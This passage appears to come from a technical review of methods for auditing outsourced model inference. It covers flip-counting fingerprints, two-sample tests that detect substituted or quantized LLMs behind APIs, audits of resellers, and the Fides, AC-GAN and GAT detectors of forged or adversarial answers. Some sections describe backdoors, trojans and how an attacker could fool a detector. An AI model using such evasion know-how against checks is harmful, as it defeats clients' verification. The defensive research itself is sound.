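Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, measured how often modifying a model changes its answers to such pictures. They tested nine combinations of network and dataset, with 30 modified models for each. The modifications included fine-tuning, backdoors, flipped bits, quantization and pruning, which removes some of the weights. On average, a modification changed the model's answers to about 7% of ordinary pictures.

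If each query has a 7% chance of flipping, ten flips take $10/0.07$, or about 143 queries on average. A client that sends exactly 143 has only slightly better than an even chance of seeing ten. To have a 95% chance, it needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{k=10}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.07^k\,0.93^{\,n-k} \ge 0.95$$

which is about 221.

Looking for a single flip takes only 42 queries for the same confidence, but an honest server can also produce one, because rounding differences between machines can change the answer when two classes are nearly tied. If this happened on 0.5% of ordinary pictures, 42 queries to an honest server would produce at least one flip 19% of the time. The chance of ten or more flips in 221 queries would be less than one in a million.

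The constructed pictures flipped more often:

| Test pictures | Answers that flipped | Queries for ten flips, on average | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 143 | 42 |
| Sensitive-sample | 13.0% | 77 | 22 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 48 | 13 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 34 | 9 |
| Steep-boundary | 49.4% | 20 | 5 |

However, Hoque and colleagues also found that a server can tell queries chosen for sensitivity from ordinary ones, which can cancel their advantage. A client that doesn't trust the server should therefore plan its query budget around ordinary pictures. The client can spread these queries out over time, but detection then takes longer. At ten test pictures a day, ten flips would take about two weeks on average.

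The 7% is an average over many modifications. Some modifications, such as a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test pictures, flip far fewer answers. If a modification flips 0.5% of answers, the client needs about 598 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, and rounding differences in an unmodified model may flip answers just as often.

### Comparing batches of text

Language-model services are harder to test because they can give different replies to the same prompt even when they run the correct model. The model produces a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An auditor therefore has to collect many replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then use a two-sample test to judge whether both batches could come from the same distribution.

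*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two batches of replies using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of replies within each batch with their similarity across batches. It scores the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. If every word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on a mat" match at four of six positions.

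To find out how large a discrepancy could arise by chance, the auditor can pool the replies, split them at random into two new batches and recalculate the discrepancy. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012. An auditor who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% would conclude that the service differs from the trusted copy.

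Gao and colleagues collected 250 replies from each side, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the median true-positive rate was 77.4% for models that had been quantized or given a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that marks text as machine-written. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test still detected every replacement by a model from another family. It detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials.

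Matching by position can also cause false alarms, because one extra or missing character shifts everything after it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each reply from Mistral 7B. The position-matching test flagged the service every time, but in only 21% of trials after they restored the space.

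Their own test needs one reply per prompt from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model. For each token in a reply, the local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains. The auditor then finds the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over $n$ prompts, with the shares sorted as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly they are spread:

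$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n} - r_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

If the service's replies to four prompts rank above 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 of the local replies, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is 0.023. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the service's replies consistently rank above most local ones.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations and varied the share of requests sent to a quantized substitute from 0% to 100%. Averaged over that range, their test's detection rate for 4-bit substitutes was 39% to 64%, depending on the model, compared with 21% to 63% for position matching. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, their test averaged 4.9%, about the rate that false alarms alone would produce.

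*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found quantization hard to detect from text. On smaller models, position matching detected it less than 20% of the time in every case. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A change that barely affects the text may do a client little harm, but the client could still be paying for the original model and getting a quantized one.

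All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which an auditor can't run if the weights are secret. It can use the developer's official service as the reference instead, as *KBF* does. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit of relays, which are companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares relays with a reference by counting how often each possible response to a prompt occurs, and applies a chi-square test to the counts. It then combines the p-values from all $m$ prompts with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, this is

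$$T = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tan\big((0.5 - p_j)\pi\big), \qquad p = 0.5 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and three others give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.004. Averaging them would give 0.375 and hide the one informative prompt.

### Using probabilities instead of text

Some language-model services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The logarithms of the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the auditor averages them for each token and computes

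$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two samples. If one token's average moves from −0.20 to −0.26 and another's from −2.10 to −1.90, $S$ is 0.13. Random splits of the pooled data again show whether this is larger than chance would produce.

On 290 modified versions of five open models, this method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for position matching. When the modification was pruning, it reached an AUC of 0.9 with only about a thousandth of the weights removed, while position matching needed half of them removed. At the prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $146 with position matching. Chauvin and colleagues also tried endpoints, each of which is one company's deployment of one model, through OpenRouter, a gateway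 to many services. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned these probabilities.

A client of an image classifier that returns whole prediction vectors can likewise detect small changes. If the probability of cat for a recorded picture falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the predicted class is still cat, but the vector shows the change. The client may need far fewer than 143 queries, although the measurements for language models don't show how many.

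### What audits of real services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no audited company learned of the results before publication.

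In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without disclosing how they obtain it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, a fingerprinting tool, which matches replies against a database of known models, identified a model other than the one advertised. On two of the services, the replies from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

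Position matching flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints on competition mathematics and 16 on graduate-level science questions. On test endpoints whose models Zhang and colleagues controlled, it wrongly flagged 4.67% of those serving the claimed model and missed 18.67% of those serving a substitute. False alarms at that rate would account for only about one of the flagged endpoints on each set of questions.

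Passing one set of test questions is weak evidence that a model will do well on others. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mathematics test on all three services, but on those services it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% on Google's official service. A client should therefore choose test prompts that resemble its own work.

Models also change over time. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected nine changes across 14 endpoints at the company Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. Their method can't distinguish between changes caused by a new model, new software or different hardware.

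### When an honest service fails the test

A failed test shows that the service's answers differ from the reference, but the service may still be running the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies choose settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions added to every request) and the temperature, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference setup will mistake these choices for a different model. It is safer to flag a service only if it differs from every setup the auditor considers acceptable, as Gao and colleagues did for numerical precision. This reduces false alarms but makes real substitutions harder to detect.

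Substitution is also harder to detect if the service uses the wrong model for only some requests. Gao and colleagues define maximum mean discrepancy as the squared distance between the average features of two batches. If a tenth of the replies come from the substitute, the average moves a tenth as far and the discrepancy falls to a hundredth, so the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many replies. Counting flips on an image classifier is less affected. The flip rate falls only tenfold, from 7% to 0.7%, and observing ten flips takes about 1,430 queries on average. At such a low rate, though, rounding differences in an honest service could cause as many flips as the substitution.

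### Lasting changes and single answers

Test queries can detect a change that lasts long enough to affect them as well as the client's own requests, such as a replaced, retrained or quantized model. They are a poor defence against an attack on a single answer. If a server forges one answer in 10,000 at random, the chance that 221 test queries receive any forged answer is about 2%. If it forges only the answer to one particular photograph, the chance is zero. Test queries also can't detect that someone perturbed a picture before the client sent it, because the model is unchanged.

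*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models. Two-sample tests check whether a service's replies are distributed like the reference model's, not whether it produced a particular reply correctly. Without a cryptographic proof, checking one reply requires running the model again. If the service and the auditor use the same random seed (the starting value for the random choices), a trusted copy of the model should pick nearly the same tokens as the service. One such method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The trusted copy can process a finished reply in a single pass, typically at three to ten times the throughput of generating it, but the auditor still has to run the full model on a machine it trusts.

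## Training the detector against a network that invents attacks

The Fides client uses a small detector to estimate from the two prediction vectors whether the service model's answer is genuine, which avoids rerunning the full model. The provider has to train this detector before anyone knows which attacks the client will face, so it also trains a second network, the generator, to forge answers, and the two networks improve by training against each other.

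### Why Fides trains a detector

No single cut-off on the divergence separates attacks from natural disagreements, but a rule that flags several ranges of values can do better. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, flagging Jeffreys divergences between 1 and 3 and above 8 would fit the measured means. The right ranges depend on the models and the data, so the provider has to find them from examples.

The detector's training examples must include attacked answers. The provider could make these with known attacks, such as FGSM or prediction switching. Kumar and colleagues decided against this because a detector that learns the signatures of known attacks may miss variations on them and other kinds of attack. Their generator is given no list of attacks and learns to produce whatever the current detector accepts.

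### The game between the two networks

The method adapts the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In an ordinary GAN, a generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into synthetic pictures, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a picture is real:

$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this quantity and the generator to decrease it. If the generator reproduces the real pictures perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every picture. That suits a developer who wants realistic pictures, but Fides uses the discriminator as the client's detector, so it has to work after training.

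For each of the provider's private training pictures, let $s$ be the service model's vector, $v$ the verification model's and $g$ the generator's forged vector. Let $g_y$ be the probability that the forged vector gives to the true class. The Fides objective is then

$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}[\ln D(s, v)] + \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 - D(g, v))] - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 - g_y)]$$

The Fides paper uses the whole vector $G(x)$ where $g_y$ appears here. But it describes the term as a penalty for predicting the true label, which suggests that the single probability is intended.

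A round of training works as follows:

1. The provider runs the service model, the verification model and the generator on a batch of pictures.
2. It pairs the genuine vector with the verification model's vector, pairs the forged vector with the same one, and computes the cross-entropy of each pair.
3. It adjusts the detector to give the genuine pair a higher score and the forged pair a lower one.
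4. It adjusts the generator to give the forged pair a higher score while keeping the true class's probability low.

The same forgeries also train the re-classification network, which helps to recover the true class after an alarm.

The detector's loss is

$$L_D = -\ln D(s, v) - \ln(1 - D(g, v))$$

The term $-\ln D(s,v)$ penalises the detector for giving a genuine answer a low score, and $-\ln(1 - D(g,v))$ penalises it for giving a forged one a high score. The printed version also multiplies the second term by one minus the label, which has no effect because forgeries have the label 0.

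The generator's loss is

$$L_G = -\ln D(g, v) - \ln(1 - g_y)$$

The term $-\ln D(g,v)$ rewards forgeries that the detector accepts, and $-\ln(1-g_y)$ rewards a low probability for the true class. The objective above uses $\ln(1 - D(g,v))$ for the first purpose, but $-\ln D(g,v)$ works better early in training. When the detector gives a forgery a score of 0.01, $-\ln D$ is about 100 times as steep as $\ln(1 - D)$, so the generator learns faster from forgeries that the detector confidently rejects.

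The photograph of a cat from earlier shows how the two parts of the generator's loss interact. The genuine vector is $(0.90, 0.07, 0.03)$ for cat, dog and truck. The detector scores in this table are invented for illustration:

| Forged vector | Detector score | $-\ln D$ | $-\ln(1-g_y)$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the genuine vector | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Top two swapped | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.07 | 3.98 |
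| Top two averaged | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 1.87 |

If the attacking network copies the genuine vector, the detector can do no better than chance, but the network incurs a large loss because cat still has a probability of 0.90. The full swap removes that loss but is easy to detect. Training therefore favours something like the careful forgery, which resembles the output of an unattacked but uncertain model.

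Fides differs from an ordinary GAN in two ways. The penalty on the true class keeps the generator from turning into the service model, which would leave the detector with nothing to learn. The generator also takes real pictures as input instead of random numbers, so at any stage of training it produces only one forgery per picture, whereas an attacker on ImageNet could choose any of 999 wrong classes. The loss doesn't reward variety, so the detector trains on varied attacks only because there are many pictures and the generator keeps changing.

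### Where the training can go wrong

The generator's loss doesn't guarantee that a forgery changes the predicted class. In the example, $(0.50, 0.47, 0.03)$ still predicts cat. If the detector gave it a score of 0.30, as it did the careful forgery, the generator's loss would be 1.90, almost the same as for that forgery. The detector would then learn to flag some uncertain but correct answers. A provider could avoid this by leaving forgeries that don't change the class out of the detector's training.

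Pictures that the service model misclassifies cause a different problem. If it classifies a cat as a dog, the generator can copy the genuine vector and incur only a small penalty for the true class. The detector then receives the same pair of vectors labelled once as genuine and once as forged. Penalising the class that the service model predicts, instead of the true class, would prevent this.

The provider trains the detector on the same private pictures that it used to train the service and verification models. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on pictures they were trained on, so natural disagreements are probably rarer in the detector's training than in use. Natural disagreements are the cases that the detector most needs to tell apart from attacks. Training the detector on pictures held back from both models would give it a more realistic mix.

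Even with perfect training, the detector learns to recognise the generator's forgeries, which may differ from an attacker's. Suppose a certain pair of vectors occurs with probability $p$ among honest answers and $q$ among forged ones. The detector's average loss on this pair is lowest when its score is

$$D = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

If the pair is three times as common among honest answers as among forged ones, the best score is 0.75. Flagging every score below 0.5 then gives the highest balanced accuracy any detector could reach against the generator. An attacker whose forgeries follow a different distribution may get through more often.

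### Network sizes and inputs

The generator starts as a copy of the trained service model, including its weights, with four extra fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The forgeries therefore come from a network that already classifies well, and the provider doesn't have to train one from scratch.

The detector and the re-classification network each have three hidden layers, with 128, 256 and 128 units. Kumar and colleagues built two versions of each network, one that receives both prediction vectors and one that receives only their cross-entropy. With a single output, the cross-entropy version of the detector has about 66,000 weights for any dataset. The vector version has about 68,000 for CIFAR-10 and 322,000 for ImageNet, where it needs 2,000 inputs. Both are much smaller than the ResNet service model, which has 60.4 million weights.

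The two versions had similar accuracy and F1 scores. In principle, the vectors contain all the information in the cross-entropy and more, so either the extra information helped little or the small network did not learn to use it. The cross-entropy version reduces each answer to one number, so it can only learn which ranges of that number to flag.

### Detection results

Kumar and colleagues drew about 9,000 pictures at random from each dataset and attacked the service model's answers, its inputs or the model itself. They added the untouched answers to the same pictures as the no-attack cases. They don't specify whether all these pictures came from outside the training sets. If some did not, the results would be too favourable. The detector's accuracy, meaning the share of all answers that it judged correctly, was:

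| Data and attack | ResNet | DenseNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, naive switching | 95.07% | 96.24% | 97.36% |
| CIFAR-10, advanced switching | 95.27% | 96.36% | 97.59% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM or PGD | 89.25% | 95.11% | 95.89% |
| CIFAR-10, trojan | 95.23% | 96.34% | 97.57% |
| CIFAR-100, naive switching | 91.57% | 89.87% | 92.68% |
| CIFAR-100, advanced switching | 86.62% | 82.24% | 90.18% |
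| CIFAR-100, FGSM or PGD | 94.42% | 95.63% | 93.22% |
| CIFAR-100, trojan | 96.86% | 97.14% | 96.64% |
| ImageNet, naive switching | 84.36% | 82.37% | 83.56% |
| ImageNet, advanced switching | 78.87% | 76.08% | 76.39% |
| ImageNet, FGSM or PGD | 87.94% | 86.95% | 85.31% |
| ImageNet, trojan | 89.42% | 88.18% | 88.22% |

Advanced switching, which includes averaging the top two probabilities, was the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Even without an attack, models often divide probability between similar classes on these datasets, so a vector split between two classes looks normal. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples were the hardest to detect. Some of the perturbations may have been counted as attacks even though they didn't change the service model's predicted class.

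The detector did best against trojans on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the generator never builds one. This supports the claim that the training carries over to new attacks, but the detector receives only vectors, so a trojan that makes the service model give a confident wrong answer looks the same as a forged confident answer. Kumar and colleagues also did not train a comparison detector on known attacks, so their experiments can't show how much the generator contributes.

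The Fides paper gives an average accuracy of 91.15%, close to the 90.6% average of the table's entries. It claims an accuracy above 87% for ImageNet, but the ImageNet entries average about 84%, and all those for prediction switching are below 85%.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the service model's accuracy, but that cannot fully explain them. The detector averaged 83.4% for EfficientNet on ImageNet and 92.4% for ResNet on CIFAR-100, even though EfficientNet is the more accurate service model. The gap in accuracy between the service and verification models may matter more, since it is much wider for that ImageNet pair.

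### Estimating the false alarms

Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, and Kumar and colleagues don't report the two separately. They do report F1 scores, which make an estimate possible. The calculation assumes equal numbers of attacked and untouched answers in each test, as the test design suggests, and treats untouched answers as the positive class, since Fides labels them 1. If $A$ is the accuracy, the share of untouched answers that the detector accepts is

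$$h = \frac{F_1\,(1 - A)}{1 - F_1}$$

The false-positive rate is then $1 - h$, and the true-positive rate is $2A - h$.

For ResNet on CIFAR-10, the four attacks give values of $h$ between 90.4% and 90.6%. This consistency supports the assumptions, because the untouched answers are the same in every test. The other eight model pairs show the same pattern, apart from two ImageNet F1 scores that don't fit their accuracies and may be misprints. The estimated rates, rounded to whole percentages, are:

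| Data and model | False positives | Naive switching caught | Advanced switching caught | FGSM or PGD caught | Trojans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 9% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 7% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 5% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 6% | 89% | 79% | 95% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 5% | 85% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
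| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet | 7% | 92% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 20% | 89% | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 23% | 88% | 75% | 97% | 99% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 23% | 90% | 75% | 93% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught nearly every attack except some adversarial examples, and most of its errors were false alarms. On ImageNet, it flagged more than a fifth of untouched answers as attacks and still missed about a quarter of the advanced switching attacks.

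Comparing the two models' predicted classes might work about as well as the trained detector on ImageNet. Suppose the models disagree on a share $d$ of untouched pictures, and the client flags every answer whose top class differs from the verification model's. The false-positive rate is then $d$. The client catches at least $1 - d$ of the switching attacks, because changing the class always creates a difference where the models had agreed. Its accuracy on a balanced test is therefore at least $1 - d$. For ResNet on ImageNet, this rule would match or beat the trained detector against advanced switching if the models disagreed on no more than 21% of untouched pictures. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed.

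Training may have helped more on CIFAR-10. The EfficientNet models there disagree on at most 6.4% of pictures, so the simple rule would be at least 93.6% accurate against prediction switching. The trained detector was about 97.5% accurate, which is at most four points better.

### Training a GAN on the pictures themselves

The Fides detector never receives the photograph, so it can't tell a forgery that matches the verification model's mistake from genuine agreement. A detector that also receives the photograph might catch the error.

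Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, train such a detector without any attacked pictures. They use an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, whose generator receives a class as well as random numbers. Its output $G(z|c)$ should look like a picture of class $c$. The discriminator gives the probability $D(x)$ that picture $x$ is real, and the probability $p_D(c|x)$ that it belongs to class $c$. Training uses two quantities:

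$$L_{\text{source}} = \mathbb{E}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 - D(G(z|c')))]$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}[\ln p_D(c|x)] + \mathbb{E}[\ln p_D(c'|G(z|c'))]$$

Here $c$ is the true class of a real picture and $c'$ is a randomly chosen class for a synthetic one. The discriminator maximises $L_{\text{source}} + L_{\text{class}}$, so it learns to spot synthetic pictures and to classify. The generator minimises $L_{\text{source}} - L_{\text{class}}$, so it learns to produce pictures that pass as real and clearly belong to class $c'$.

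After training, the detector uses the picture $x$ and the class $\hat c$ that the service model predicted. It computes three statistics:

- $S_R = D(x)$, which is low if the picture looks unlike the training pictures.
- $S_C = p_D(\hat c|x)$, which is low if the discriminator doubts the predicted class.
- $S_g = \min_z \|x - G(z|\hat c)\|^2$, which is high if the generator can't closely reproduce the picture as a member of the predicted class.

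The version that performed best on colour pictures adds the logarithms of $S_R$ and $S_C$ and flags a picture when the sum is too low. For example, an untouched picture of a cat might have $D(x) = 0.8$ and a cat probability of 0.9, which gives a sum of −0.33. An adversarial picture of a cat that the service model labels a dog might have $D(x) = 0.6$ and a dog probability of 0.05, which gives −3.51. Another version fits a multivariate normal distribution to all three statistics and flags pictures with unlikely combinations of values.

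Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier with FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, because a client is unlikely to accept more false alarms than that. The table shows this area divided by 0.2, which is the average true-positive rate over that range. Guessing would score 10%. "High-confidence" attacks gave the wrong class a probability above 90%. Tiny-ImageNet contains small pictures in 200 classes.

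| Detector | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, high-confidence | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, high-confidence | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner, high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN, discriminator only | 96% | 94% | 91% | 77% |
| AC-GAN, all three statistics | 96% | 90% | 81% | Not reported |
| AC-GAN, generator only | 76% | 9% | 10% | Not reported |
| f-AnoGAN, a GAN without classes | 49% | 29% | 28% | 29% |
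| ADA, a model of the classifier's internal layers | 86% | 80% | 89% | 66% |
| SID, trained on a different known attack | 79% | 74% | 69% | Not reported |

The generator did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 because it could not reproduce even unaltered pictures well. AC-GANs are also prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same picture every time, and this is more likely when there are more classes. The poor results for f-AnoGAN suggest that the predicted class carries much of the useful information. For example, when an altered picture of a cat is classified as a dog, it is easier to detect by checking whether it looks like a typical dog than by checking whether it looks like a typical picture.

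Results for SID provide some evidence about supervised training, which Kumar and colleagues avoided. SID is designed to learn from known attacks, so Wang and colleagues trained it on FGSM and tested it on Carlini-Wagner, then did the reverse. It generalized fairly well to the attack it hadn't been trained on, but still did worse than the AC-GAN discriminator. The two detectors also differ in design, so the choice of training examples explains at most part of the gap.

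These tests left out every untouched picture that the classifier got wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the classifier's accuracy was 61.35%, that excluded more than a third of the pictures. The discriminator would often reject the predicted class on such pictures, so without an attack, a client would get more alarms than these results imply.

The discriminator can also suggest a corrected class by choosing the one with the highest $p_D$, excluding the class that the service model predicted. On the high-confidence adversarial examples that the detector caught, this was right 84.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 89.6% on MNIST. Without the exclusion, the correction was almost as accurate, at 82.7% on CIFAR-10. After a false alarm, excluding the predicted class guarantees a wrong correction if the service model was right.

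Wang and colleagues got better corrections from another network, based on an image-translation method called pix2pix. They trained it to recover clean pictures from copies with random noise, then passed its reconstructions to the original classifier. The classifier then gave the correct class for 86.3% of the same kinds of examples on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST.

A client could use the discriminator with a service that returns only the predicted class. The discriminator should also catch some forged answers, because if a server reports "dog" for an ordinary image of a cat, $p_D(\text{dog}|x)$ will be low, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The drawback is the amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, the discriminator is based on ResNet-18, the same architecture as the classifier it checks, so a client that can run it could probably run the classifier too. On a desktop graphics card,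 one check took 0.002 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 seconds for Tiny-ImageNet, while training took about 1.4 and 15.2 hours.

An attacker who knows the discriminator can compute its gradients and design a perturbation that fools both it and the classifier. With no limit on the size of the change, Wang and colleagues succeeded on every picture they tried, although this took larger changes than fooling the classifier alone. Their printed formula minimises the discriminator's probabilities, but an attacker should maximise them, since minimising them would make the attack easier to detect.

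### Training one detector for each class

In *GAT*, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019) train a separate detector for each class, using attacks during training but no trained network to generate them. The dog detector, for instance, learns to accept unaltered pictures of dogs and reject pictures of other things that were perturbed to look like dogs to the detector. When the service model predicts dog, the client runs only the dog detector. If the detector rejects the picture, the client treats the prediction as the result of an attack.

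If $d_k(x)$ is the probability that detector $k$ gives to picture $x$ being an untouched member of class $k$, its training can take the form

$$\min_{d_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\big[-\ln d_k(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} -\ln\big(1 - d_k(x + \delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum does the job of the generator in a GAN. For each picture from another class, training searches for the perturbation that the current detector is most likely to accept, then adjusts the detector to reject it. If the dog detector gives an ordinary cat a score of 0.02, the loss is only 0.02. If a perturbation raises the score to 0.60, the loss becomes 0.92, so the detector learns mainly from the perturbed version.

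This search produces a new attack for each picture at every step, whereas the generator in Fides has to learn one rule for forging answers to all pictures. Searching takes more computation because every step needs another gradient. The number of detectors also grows with the number of classes, so a client of an ImageNet classifier would need a thousand, although it would run only one for each answer.

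Yin and colleagues also use each detector as an unnormalised density model, which scores how typical a picture is of a class, though the scores don't add up to one over all possible pictures. The client can use these scores as another way to detect adversarial examples, and can classify each example by choosing the class it is most typical of.

Yin and colleagues report that their detectors can withstand an attacker who has full knowledge of the detectors but can change the picture only within a fixed limit. A later version of *GAT* refers readers to Tramèr and colleagues (2020) for a more thorough evaluation. Like the AC-GAN discriminator, these detectors check a picture against a claimed class, so they might also catch a server that reports "dog" for an unaltered picture of a cat. Their training covers this case as long as $S$ includes making no change.

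## Recovering the true class after an alarm

After an alarm, the client shouldn't trust the service model's answer, but it doesn't yet have a better one. Fides tries to recover the true class from the two prediction vectors the client already has. Other systems clean the picture and classify it again, which makes more sense when an attacker perturbed the picture before the client sent it.

### Five cases instead of a class

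The re-classification network in Fides estimates which of the two models is right, so it has five outputs regardless of how many classes the service model has. Kumar and colleagues label the cases C1 to C5. In C1 both models are right. In C2 only the service model is right, and in C3 only the verification model is. In C4 the models give different wrong classes, and in C5 they give the same wrong class.

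For each training picture, the network receives the forged vector $g$, the verification model's vector $v$ and the cross-entropy between them. Its loss is

$$L_R = -\sum_{c=1}^{5} y_c \ln R_c(g, v)$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct case and 0 for the other four, and $R_c$ is the probability that the network gives to case $c$. If the correct case is C3, the loss is 0.36 when the network gives C3 a probability of 0.70 and 2.30 when it gives C3 only 0.10. The printed formula omits the subscript on $R$, but each case needs its own probability.

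Kumar and colleagues describe the network as predicting the original class, but they don't explain how the client gets from a case to a class. That depends on which answer the label describes. It could be the answer that the client received, which may be a forgery, or the service model's genuine answer, which the attacker has replaced. The wording of the paper allows both readings, and they lead to different rules:

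| Case | Class to return if the label describes the received answer | Class to return if the label describes the genuine answer |
|---|---|---|
| C1, both right | Either model's class, since they match | The verification model's class |
| C2, only the service model right | The received class | Unknown, though the received vector may contain a clue |
| C3, only the verification model right | The verification model's class | The verification model's class |
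| C4, both wrong, different classes | None | None |
| C5, both wrong, same class | None | None |

In C4 and C5, neither model predicts the true class, so the network can't supply it. On the first reading, a CIFAR-10 client can rule out two classes in C4, leaving eight, and one in C5, leaving nine.

C2 is a problem only on the second reading, where the service model was right but the client did not receive its answer. The careful forgery of the cat photograph was $(0.48495, 0.48505, 0.03)$ for cat, dog and truck. The original class, cat, is still the runner-up, so the client could recover it by returning the class with the second-highest probability. This rule isn't part of Fides, and it fails against other forgeries. If the attacker swaps cat with truck in the genuine vector, the client receives $(0.03, 0.07, 0.90)$, and the runner-up is dog.

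A forged answer can also be right by accident. Suppose the service model misclassifies a cat as a dog and returns $(0.30, 0.60, 0.10)$. An attacker who swaps the top two values without knowing the true class corrects the mistake. Apart from such accidents and the runner-up rule, the client can recover the true class after an attack only if the verification model already predicts it.

### The network against a simpler rule

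Kumar and colleagues report an average re-classification accuracy of 80% across the nine pairs of models. The best result was 94%, for EfficientNet on CIFAR-10. Their conclusion gives 98% for detection and re-classification together, but their abstract gives 98% for detection alone.

These accuracies cover only the answers that the detector flagged. For ResNet on ImageNet, the detector caught an estimated 78% of advanced switching attacks. If the network then sorted 80% of those correctly, the client would get the right case for about 62% of all the attacks. It would get the right class less often, because a correct C4 or C5 leaves the client without a class. The accuracy figures probably still count those answers as successes, since the network has five outputs.

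After every alarm, the client could return the verification model's class instead of using the network. The verification models' accuracy averages 82% over the nine pairs and reaches 96.91% for EfficientNet on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than the network's 80% and 94%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the verification models were scored on every test picture and the network only on flagged answers. Kumar and colleagues don't make this comparison.

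Under either reading, a network that had learned nothing and gave the same answer for every attacked item would also score about as high as the best published result. On the first reading, if every forged answer is wrong, C3 is correct whenever the verification model is right. A network that always chose C3 would therefore be right as often as the verification model, and its client would always return that model's class. On the second reading, the best constant choice is C1, which is correct whenever both models were right before the attack. For EfficientNet on CIFAR-10, the two models' accuracies imply that this is true of between 93.7% and 96.7% of items.

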